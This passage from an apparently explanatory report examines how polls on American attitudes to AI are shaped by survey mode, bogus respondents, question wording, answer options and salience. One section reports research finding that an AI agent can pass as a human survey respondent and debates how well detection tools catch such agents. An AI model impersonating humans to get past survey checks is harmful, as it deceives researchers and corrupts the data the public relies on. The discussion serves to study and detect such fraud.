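Different people answer telephone and web polls, so comparing the two doesn't show how large this effect is. Pew avoided this problem in an experiment described in *From Telephone to the Web* (2015). In the summer of 2014, it randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same 60 questions either by telephone or on the web. The answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce an average difference of only about 1.5 points.

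The largest difference was 18 points, with 62% of people on the telephone saying they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. People on the telephone were also more likely to say that groups such as gay people and Hispanics faced a lot of discrimination, while people on the web were more likely to give politicians the worst possible rating. These differences fit Keeter's view that people try to make a good impression on an interviewer. They don't prove that the web answers are more accurate, since the experiment had no independent measure of how satisfied people were with their family life.

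Pew ran the experiment before most pollsters asked about AI, so it indicates only the likely size of the effect. If Quinnipiac's telephone poll and Gallup's web poll differed by 5 points on how many people worry about AI, the difference between telephone and web polling alone could explain the gap.

### Respondents who don't try to tell the truth

Some people answer online polls without trying to be truthful, usually to collect a reward. Survey researchers call them bogus respondents. Many of them say yes to whatever the pollster asks. This is an extreme form of acquiescence, or yea-saying, which sincere respondents also show when they are confused or have no opinion.

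To find out how common bogus respondents are, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed answers from 11,114 opt-in respondents whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. Four trap questions asked about things that almost certainly no respondent had done. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew made up. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of the four. Mercer also found that 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In an earlier Pew study with 16 such questions, only 1% to 2% of people in random panels said yes to 10 or more.

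Mercer then tested three ways of removing bogus respondents. The first was to drop everyone who failed a trap question. The second was to use a commercial screening system that checks people's answers and devices before a survey begins. The third was to ask for people's names and addresses and keep only those who appeared in a voter file, a national database of registered voters.

| Method | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average effect of answer order | Reported presidential vote |
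|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | Harris ahead by 3 |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | Harris ahead by 6 |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points | Harris ahead by 7 |

The effect of answer order is how much more often people chose an answer when it came first, as careless respondents tend to do. Matching respondents to the voter file made both this effect and yea-saying worse. The half of respondents who declined to give their names and addresses were more careful than those who agreed. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Someone who says yes to everything will presumably also agree to give personal details, and some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own.

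The last column shows how two errors can offset each other. Trump beat Kamala Harris by about 2 points. Sincere respondents in the sample leaned too far towards Harris, while bogus ones disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump. Mercer suspects that many bogus respondents pick the winner, because in an earlier study they favoured Joe Biden when asked about 2020. Removing the bogus respondents improved the data but moved the estimate further from the election result. A poll can therefore get one figure right because its errors cancel out, and its other figures may still be wrong.

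Yea-saying distorts estimates of rare views the most. Suppose that 7% of respondents say yes to everything, and that 3% of the rest believe their chatbot is in love with them. The poll will show 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.098, or about 10%, more than three times the true figure. Now suppose respondents are asked whether the government should regulate AI, and 60% of the sincere ones say yes. The poll will show 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.60, or about 63%, which is close enough to the true figure that few readers would be misled.

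Bogus respondents probably inflated the result of a December 2023 poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. A month later, Pew Research Center asked a random panel the same question for *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, and 3% of people under 30 agreed. To turn 3% into 20%, about 17.5% of the supposed young people in the first poll would have had to agree with everything. That is a lot, but bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers especially want such people. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of those who claimed to be under 30 also claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

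Polls on AI often highlight what young people think, and some ask about unusual behaviour, such as having a chatbot as a romantic partner. A surprising figure from an opt-in panel about unusual behaviour among young people deserves little trust until someone replicates it with a random sample.

### Answers written by AI

The political scientist Sean Westwood found in 2025 that an AI agent can pass as a human survey respondent, according to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Westwood called this a potentially existential threat to online surveys.

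In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion goes much too far. They distinguish between a person who uses a chatbot for some answers, an agent that completes a survey after somebody gives it the link, and an agent that joins a panel and keeps taking surveys undetected. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. To stay in a panel, an agent would also need a believable history and have to pass identity and device checks. They also complain that nobody can verify the results because Westwood did not release the code, although releasing it might have helped fraudsters. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

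Prolific also paid for the most direct evidence on how common the problem is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 study that collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies and 400 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A detection tool made by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of the responses from the 12 companies as likely to be non-human, but about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspect old-fashioned scripts that fill in forms, not modern AI, because most of the flagged answers were poor, while chatbots they tested on the same survey did better than people.

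In a test, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But 124 surveys are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%, so all the flagged responses from the 12 companies might have come from people. It is more worrying that the tool could miss AI responses, because someone who builds an agent to commit fraud would try to make it harder to detect than those in the test. Westwood, who declined to join the study, objects that outside researchers can't examine the tool. The participants also had good records with the companies, so the results may not apply to panels that let in anyone.

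Mercer likewise classed only 1% of the open-ended answers in Pew's opt-in survey as probably written by AI, but could identify only the obvious ones, and the survey dates from 2024. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports a much higher figure for people who use chatbots for help, approaching a third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of writing. For now, people who cheat seem to be a bigger problem than agents that act alone. In a survey about AI, their answers could be misleading because they would contain chatbot-generated opinions about chatbots.

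Panels that choose their members at random offer little reward for large-scale fraud. Kennedy imagines someone who earns $30,000 a month from opt-in panels by using five fake accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey. A member of Pew's panel has one account, receives fewer than two surveys a month and earns an average of $11 for each, so cheating would bring in at most about $22 a month. An honest panel member who is unsure what to think about AI could still ask a chatbot.

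## How wording and answer options change the result

Even honest panel members have to answer the question the pollster wrote, usually by choosing from the pollster's list. Roser compared five surveys from March to October 2026 to see how much the wording and answer options affect what Americans appear to think of AI. All five asked for an overall opinion, but each asked differently.

### Five surveys, five questions

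Four of the five questions and results below come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the Quinnipiac University Poll. The fifth question and its results come from an Ipsos poll. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that poll's results on AI, and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) gives its sample size. Quotation marks show the pollsters' exact words.

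| Survey | Question | Answers offered | Sample | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" | More concerned than excited, the reverse, or both equally | 3,488, mostly web, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm, more good, equal amounts | 3,270, web, May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
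| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next 10 years | Five steps from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle | 1,320, online panel, June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether, in "your day-to-day life", AI will do more good than harm | More good than harm, more harm than good | 1,397, telephone, March | 55% | – | 34% |
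| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Degrees of good and bad, up to "extremely" | 2,545, online panel, October | 57% | – | 42% |

The rest gave no opinion or skipped the question. In the Ipsos poll, the two sides add up to 99%, which leaves at most about 1% for a middle answer.

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five polls. The gap ranges from 15 percentage points in the Ipsos poll to 43 in Pew's. Even the smallest gap is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference between Ipsos' two figures is only about 4 points. Strongly negative answers also outnumber strongly positive ones. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. In Annenberg's, 21% expected a very negative impact on the country and 8% a very positive one.

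The size of the positive minority, however, depends almost entirely on the survey. It is 9% in two surveys and 42% in another. The finding is also less secure for parts of the public than for the whole. Roser points out that Pew found more concern than excitement in both parties, with 49% of Republicans more concerned and only around one in ten more excited. But when Ipsos made people choose between good and bad, 51% of Republicans said AI was good for society and 47% said it was bad.

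### What a middle answer does

Much of the variation probably comes from whether the poll offered a middle option. In Pew's poll, which did, 37% chose it and 9% were positive, compared with 34% positive in Quinnipiac's poll, which did not.

Gallup's and Quinnipiac's questions are more alike, since both asked about harm and good. Quinnipiac's figures are 16 points higher than Gallup's for harm and 25 points higher for good. If the two questions were otherwise equivalent, about three in five of the people in the middle who had to pick a side picked the favourable one. Ipsos' figures give a similar result, with 18 points more for bad and 33 more for good. These calculations are rough, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, by telephone and two months earlier. They suggest that Americans in the middle lean towards AI more than those who have already made up their minds.

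The ratio of negative to positive answers also differs, at more than five to one in Pew's survey and less than 1.5 to one in Ipsos'. But Pew's ratio includes only the 61% of people who felt clearly more negative than positive, or the reverse.

A middle answer sometimes draws more people from AI's opponents than from its supporters. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered "neither" as an answer in a survey that ended the day after Quinnipiac's began. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Opposition was 16 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll and support only 3 points lower, so most of the people who chose "neither" would apparently have been opposed if they had had to choose.

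When Annenberg repeated its question in June and July, opposition to data centres had risen by about 12 points, to 61%. It rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Comparing the 61% with Quinnipiac's 65% from March would wrongly suggest that Americans were getting used to data centres.

Repeating one question is the best way to measure change, but two well-made questions can show different trends. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52% in Pew's surveys, a change small enough to be chance. In Quinnipiac's, the share who expected more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In Gallup's, the share answering "more harm" rose from 31% to 39%, while the middle group shrank from 57% (Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Survey*, 2025) to 52%. Americans may have come to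 expect more harm from AI without much change in their balance of concern and excitement.

Pollsters can also offer answers that lie outside the scale. In its October poll, Ipsos asked people which party they trusted to do a better job on each of 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans, 6% both equally and 49% neither. On the other 12 issues, between 24% and 41% chose neither. If Ipsos had offered only the two parties, the poll would have shown a Democratic lead without revealing that about half the public trusted neither party with AI.

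A "not sure" option works in a similar way. Pew offered one when asking how AI would affect the number of jobs over 20 years, and Quinnipiac asked a similar question without it.

| Effect on the number of jobs | Pew | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 71% | 70% |
| More | 5% | 7% |
| Not much difference | 10% | 18% |
| Not sure, or no answer | 15% | 5% |

The last two rows add up to 25% for Pew and 23% for Quinnipiac, so some of the people who told Quinnipiac's interviewers that AI would make little difference may have had no idea and picked the answer that sounded closest to not knowing.

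### Harm to whom, and from what

Comparisons between polls always involve several differences at once. A comparison is more informative when one pollster asks the same people the same question, with the same answer options, and changes only the subject.

| Pollster | Subject | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Day-to-day life | 34% | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | Education | 27% | 64% |
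| Quinnipiac | Health care | 43% | 45% |
| Ipsos | Society | 42% | 57% |
| Ipsos | The respondent personally | 50% | 49% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |

Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life across two surveys, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected good effects from AI than bad. A company that wanted to show that Americans welcome AI could use neutrally worded questions and ask only about medical research.

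People also tend to judge AI more harshly when they think about everyone than when they think about one person. Ipsos' figures show this, as does the October 2025 survey in University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). In that survey, 48.6% of US adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same about the average American. Second Raven's interviews found the same division in what people had pictured. The gap is widest for work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of people with a job were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own obsolete. The second figure was 41% in Annenberg's survey from about the same time, but that survey asked about losing a job or having one's hours reduced, and shorter hours are much easier to imagine than an obsolete profession.

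The way a poll describes AI can affect the answers as much as the subject of the question does. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected equal amounts. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that was repeating recent polls with different wording, found 48% for more good, 31% for more harm and 19% in between. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. Its own poll also offered more answer options between good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way did not have to choose between a strong statement and the middle.

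Wording probably doesn't explain all of the 39-point gap, though, because the two samples also differed on a question that both pollsters worded very similarly. That question was whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour. Rethink Priorities, which recruited its 2,444 respondents through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population, found 70%.

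A friendlier description of AI may explain an exception to Roser's pattern. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked in December 2025 whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good, 40% bad and 14% neither. Five months earlier, 48% had answered good and 28% bad to the same question. Naming a familiar product presumably makes people think of drafting a letter rather than of a data centre or a weapon. However, the poll sampled registered voters and came before all five of Roser's, so the mention of ChatGPT may not explain the whole difference.

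### Why Pew and Ipsos seemed to disagree

In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Americans looked much more favorable toward AI in that year's Ipsos poll, which asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half of Second Raven's respondents agreed with that statement.

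Ipsos asked people to judge the benefits of AI, while Pew asked how they felt about it. Ipsos's phrase "products and services" covers what customers buy or use, but leaves out surveillance, weapons and effects on other people's jobs. Pew asked about "increased use", so someone happy with the amount of AI in their life today could still be concerned about its spread. Pew also offered a middle answer, which 38% of people chose, while Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement.

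A nurse might rely on a translation app with patients and dread what chatbots will do to her children's schooling. She would agree with Ipsos' statement and tell Pew that she was more concerned than excited. Her two answers are consistent, and no correction to either poll would remove the difference between them.

Pollsters can avoid setting excitement against concern by asking about each separately. Quinnipiac did so in March 2026 and found 35% of Americans very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% very or somewhat concerned. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must have been both, and as many as 35% could have been. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that often the same people felt both. This fits the trouble Gallup's interviewees had in choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". But separate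 questions don't show which feeling is stronger. Quinnipiac's 35% could be read as a sign of optimism, but the poll doesn't show how many of those people were more worried than excited.

### Testing a wording directly

A pollster has to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one sample to isolate the effect of wording. YouGov did this in April 2023, shortly after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development. It split its respondents into three groups and asked all of them about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Rethink Priorities asked a separate sample a week later.

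| Version | What people read first | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, plain | Nothing | 58% |
| YouGov, one side | More than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter | 61% |
| YouGov, both sides | The letter and a short statement of opposition | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | Some technology leaders had signed, while others disagreed | 51% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried. A 3-point difference could be due to chance unless each group had about 2,000 people. Rethink Priorities attributes its lower figure to more neutral wording, and it had deliberately replaced "more than 1,000" with "some". That change may have lowered support, but the opposing argument is unlikely to have done so, since YouGov's group that read one was almost as favourable as the group that read only about the letter. Rethink Priorities also recorded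 20% of people as neutral and used a different panel. In both polls, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

This result is encouraging for pollsters, but it comes from a time when few Americans had used a chatbot and most had only just heard of a pause. It also doesn't extend to larger changes in the question. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. A poll that offered only "continue" and "stop" would have forced many of them to misstate their view. Questions about the speed of AI development can also measure different things. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held the view in its title. In March, 51% had told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they expected. The October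 figure measures disapproval of the pace, while the March figure measures surprise at it and may include people who welcomed it.

Two reasonable wordings of a question about human extinction can produce very different results. In a Quinnipiac poll that Roser dates to September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. A month later, 33% told Ipsos that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might well be concerned, because the outcome is so terrible, but would hardly call the risk high. Roser describes the 73% as people who believe that such a risk exists, which is fair only if "risk" includes very small risks.

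Setting a deadline has a similar effect. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a time limit, and 44% of respondents said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, and 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10. Rethink Priorities notes that some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future.

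### Agreeing, ticking boxes and picking the first answer

Many pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree. This lets them put a dozen statements to someone in a few minutes. But people tend to agree with a statement regardless of what it says, which is called acquiescence, and this always favours the side the pollster wrote down.

A pollster can measure how many people agree with any statement by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 10% of people agree with anything, and 60% of the others think AI will reduce the number of jobs. Then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64% will agree that AI will reduce jobs. In the other half, 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46% will agree that it won't. The two figures add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points are the people who agree with anything, whose share the pollster couldn't work out from one version alone.

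In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted in December 2025, 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI would "eliminate or reduce job opportunities", 20% disagreed and 11% had no opinion. Acquiescence apparently had little effect on this result, because Pew and Quinnipiac found 71% and 70% when they offered "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" as equal choices. But the agree/disagree format combined people who expect more jobs with people who expect no change in the 20% who disagreed. In the Pew and Quinnipiac polls, at least twice as many people expected no change as expected more jobs. Americans' opinion on this subject seems clear enough to show up with almost any wording. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next 10 years, and 65% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs.

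Questions that ask people to tick every word that applies tend to give lower figures than questions that ask about one feeling directly. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens which words described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Less than two weeks earlier, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents had said they were concerned, including 38% who were "very concerned" and others who were "somewhat" concerned. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked everyone about concern, whereas people in the YouGov poll may have left "concerned" unticked because it didn't fit, because another word, such as "cautious", fit better, or because they had stopped reading.

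Pollsters vary the order of the answers so that careless respondents don't all favour the same one. Pew shows half its respondents "more excited than concerned" first and the other half "more concerned than excited", but always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey on other subjects, gave half the sample the answers in reverse order. Ipsos kept "neither" and "both equally" at the end in its question about the parties.

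Reversing the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" for half the sample splits the error between them but doesn't remove it. Suppose that 4% of people pick whatever comes first, and that 52% of the others are more concerned and 9% more excited. If "more excited" always came first, it would get 0.96 × 9 + 4, or 12.6%. With the order reversed for half the sample, it gets 0.96 × 9 + 2, or 10.6%, and "more concerned" gets 51.9%. The figure for "more concerned" is then almost exactly right, but the figure for "more excited" is still more than a sixth too high. An answer that always comes last gets none of these votes, so always putting the middle answer last may slightly understate that group. As long as Pew keeps the same order every year, this should have little effect on the trend.

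### Polls with a purpose

Some organisations commission polls to win an argument, and the easiest way to do that is through how the question is written. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused the polling firm Blue Rose Research of doing this in its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda*, the report's last slide shows that its purpose was to find out which ways of talking about AI most increase support for Democrats.

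ITIF mainly objects to questions that made people choose between two policies. One of these questions appears below, next to an invented one that slants the same choice the other way.

| | Help for workers | Help for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose | "providing help for American workers", even at the price of limiting tech companies' profits | "providing incentives for American tech companies", even if they make money while people lose their jobs |
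| Invented opposite | Protecting existing jobs, even if it means higher prices for every family | Helping American companies build new industries, even if some workers have to retrain |

In Blue Rose's version, helping workers comes at the expense of companies' profits, which few people feel much sympathy for. In the invented version, it comes at the expense of every family. Most people chose to help workers in the real poll, but many of them might choose to help companies in the invented one. A trade-off question can be useful only if each side has a downside that its own supporters would recognise.

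ITIF also objects that Blue Rose described an economy "already rigged for the elite" and then reported that 64% agreed. Later in the survey, people read a script for a political advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says no credible evidence supports this figure.

Testing the advertisement made sense for its stated purpose, even though its facts were poor. A campaign has to show people a message to find out whether it wins votes. The result shows how people respond to that claim. Citing it as evidence of what Americans already thought is the same mistake as a street interviewer arguing with people before recording their answers.

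ITIF and Blue Rose each emphasised the result that suited them from the same survey. ITIF, which argues that technology raises living standards, accuses Blue Rose of burying the most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. Blue Rose gave more prominence to the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. ITIF calls this a science-fiction hypothetical and says that the near-even split reflects "actual public sentiment". But negative answers led by 15 points or more in the five surveys that Roser compared, none of which was designed by a political party or technology company, so the figure ITIF prefers is more favourable to AI than any of them.

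A sponsor with a stake in the issue doesn't always produce a slanted result. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, but its figure on jobs was within 2 points of Pew's and Quinnipiac's. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of statements. Besides the one on jobs, the poll asked whether people agreed that AI would expose young people to harmful content online, and 63% did. Both statements describe harms, so even accurate answers to them would only show which harms people expect from AI.

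Sponsors can also decide what to publish. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey* (2026), which covered about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google, presents "some of the findings". Pew also leaves questions out of its published results, so an incomplete release isn't proof of anything. But when the sponsor sells AI, as Google does and Pew doesn't, a reader has reason to ask for the whole questionnaire, including the questions whose answers the sponsor left out.

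## What a percentage leaves out: importance, knowledge and firmness

A poll about AI gets people thinking about AI while they answer. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) had asked 1,146 adults to list in their own words up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Of those who listed at least one, 3% mentioned technology, social media or AI. A politician who saw only one of these results might build a campaign around AI or never mention it, depending on which one they saw.

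### Worried about AI, but more worried about other things

People can be concerned about many problems at once, but AP-NORC's poll had room for only five. In that poll, 71% of people mentioned the economy, 44% immigration and 43% their personal finances. Someone who is concerned about AI but ranks it eighth would be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not among AP-NORC's 3%. The two figures differ because of salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it matters to a person compared with other issues. Even if everyone in the 3% was also among the 38% who are very concerned about human survival, more than nine in ten of that 38% would have left AI off their lists.

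The 3% is approximate. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a summary of the results, a program called Canvs AI sorted the answers and a person checked the sorting. The category also covers social media and other technology, so fewer than 3% may have meant AI. But an answer such as "AI taking jobs" may have been counted under unemployment, which 14% mentioned. Even if all of those people meant AI, the total would be no more than 17%.

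Most Americans apparently back rules for AI when a pollster proposes them, but few think to ask for them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. So opposition to government involvement doesn't seem to be why people leave AI off the list.

The nine months between the two polls explain little of the gap. Every month Gallup telephones a random sample of Americans and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, the month of Quinnipiac's poll, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the closest category Gallup has to AI, according to its *Most Important Problem*. The share was below half a percent in every month from January to July except April, when it was also 1% (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's question is stricter than AP-NORC's, because people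 gave only about 1.3 answers each, so comparing the two questions' results can't show whether AI became more or less salient during the year. But Gallup's monthly figures show no sign of a jump large enough to explain the difference between 3% and 73%.

A poll's question affects its result far more than its date does. In October 2026 AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults about the issues that would affect their vote in that November's congressional elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% counted AI among the most important, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of the five issues and could add AI without dropping another.

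| What people did | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| Counted AI among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | AP-NORC, October 2026 |
| Listed technology, social media or AI among up to five problems for the government | 3% | AP-NORC, December 2025 |
| Named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 1% | Gallup, September 2026 |

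The economy's share was also lower when people had to think of it themselves, but only slightly, at 71% in December compared with 85% in October. AI's share was more than ten times higher in October than in December.

### What a list of answers does

After the 2008 presidential election, Pew tested how reading people a list of issues affects their answers. It asked which one issue had mattered most to their vote. A random half heard five issues but could name a different one, while the other half had to think of an issue themselves.

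| Issue | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| Energy policy | 6% | Almost nobody |
| Anything not among the five | 8% | 43% |

In 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how much a list of options can change which problem people call the most important. They chose four that hardly anyone in the United States named: the quality of public schools, pollution, legalised abortion and the energy shortage. Asked without a list, 2.4% of people named one of these, but 60% chose one when they were given a list of the four and told that they could name something else. A list reminds people of things they had forgotten, but it also suggests what kind of answer the pollster wants. If a poll listed AI with three other minor concerns, a large share of Americans would probably call it the country's most important problem.

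Unprompted answers depend heavily on the news, so they are not a pure measure of what matters to people. In Gallup's monthly poll, the share naming war in the Middle East as the most important problem rose from under half a percent in February 2026 to 8% in April, then fell to 3% in July. The share naming immigration fell from 20% in February to 8% in May, though people are unlikely to have changed their views on immigration that much in three months. A serious accident involving AI could make AI a leading issue just as quickly, and the 1% figure doesn't help predict that.

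The order of two issues can even reverse when the question changes. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. But when AP-NORC asked what the government should work on, 12% mentioned the environment or climate change, four times as many as mentioned technology, social media or AI. A likely reason is that politicians have argued about the climate for decades, so people think of it as something governments deal with. They may not yet think of AI that way.

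Unprompted answers are most useful for finding reasons that nobody thought to put on a list. When Pew asked in 2025 why AI was risky, for example, the most common answer was that it weakens human abilities and connections. Only 9% of the answers concerned jobs, yet 71% of Americans told Pew a year later that AI would reduce the number of jobs. These results don't conflict, and a union planning a campaign would want to know both. When asked, most people say AI will reduce the number of jobs, but other things come to mind first when they explain why AI is dangerous.

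### Did people have an opinion before anyone asked?

A nonattitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that such answers are common. He used interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin each time.

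Suppose that a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip coins. Then s of them will take the same side twice because they mean it, and half of the others will do so by luck:

s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20

This gives s = 0.3, so about 30% of people would have real opinions. People who gradually change their minds would also give different answers over time, but their answers should change more over four years than over two. On one question, whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. This pattern fits coin-flipping rather than gradual change.

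Around 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on repealing the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had made up. *The Washington Post* repeated the experiment nationally in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion. More than half gave one when the question added that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted to repeal the act.

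The standard reply to Converse is that people who make up an answer on the spot still base it on views they already hold. Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about real but obscure laws and concluded that people guess what a law is about from its name, then answer according to their views on that subject. Someone who distrusts Clinton has a sensible reason to doubt an act that Clinton supports. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman went further, arguing that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A teacher who finds AI useful for planning lessons but fears what it does to pupils' essays may give different answers in June and September without having changed her mind. Her answers would look random in Converse's data, as if she were indifferent rather than ambivalent.

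Unlike a fictitious law, AI is real, and 95% of Americans have heard or read at least a little about it. But few know much about the specific things pollsters ask about, such as whether AI could end humanity. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 13% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives, while only about 2% gave none on the threat to human survival. The survival question is further from people's own lives, but more of them answered it, probably because saying "somewhat concerned" requires no knowledge, while weighing good against harm requires at least some idea of both.

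A poll's results limit how many respondents could have answered at random. Random answers split evenly between the two sides, so the number of people giving them can't be more than twice the number on the smaller side.

| Quinnipiac's question, September 2026 | Larger side | Smaller side | Most who could be answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important it is for the US to establish guardrails for AI | 91% important | 7% not important | 14% |
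| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support | 9% oppose | 18% |
| Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | 25% not concerned | 50% |
| Effect of AI on daily life | 53% more harm | 34% more good | 68% |

By this test, the wish for rules is the least likely to result from random answers. But people without an opinion don't necessarily answer at random. Someone who has never thought about AI policy may say yes to "guardrails" or "safety standards" just because they sound like things a responsible person would want. The general unease about AI has better support, because it appears in polls with very different wordings, including some in which people had to choose between harm and good.

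Stable national figures are weaker evidence of firm opinions than they seem. In both March and September, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while the share who expected more harm went from 55% to 53%. But national figures would also stay nearly the same if everyone answered at random each time. Pollsters can distinguish firm opinions from random answers only by interviewing the same people more than once and reporting how many switched in each direction. Among the people whom Annenberg questioned twice about data centres, for example, opposition rose by about 12 points. That could mean that 12% became opponents and nobody stopped being one, or that 30% became opponents and 18% stopped. The second case would suggest that opinions were much less firm.

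Two people can also be firmly concerned about different dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. So it would be a mistake to cite the 73% as the share of Americans who fear AI will escape human control.

### Showing people arguments

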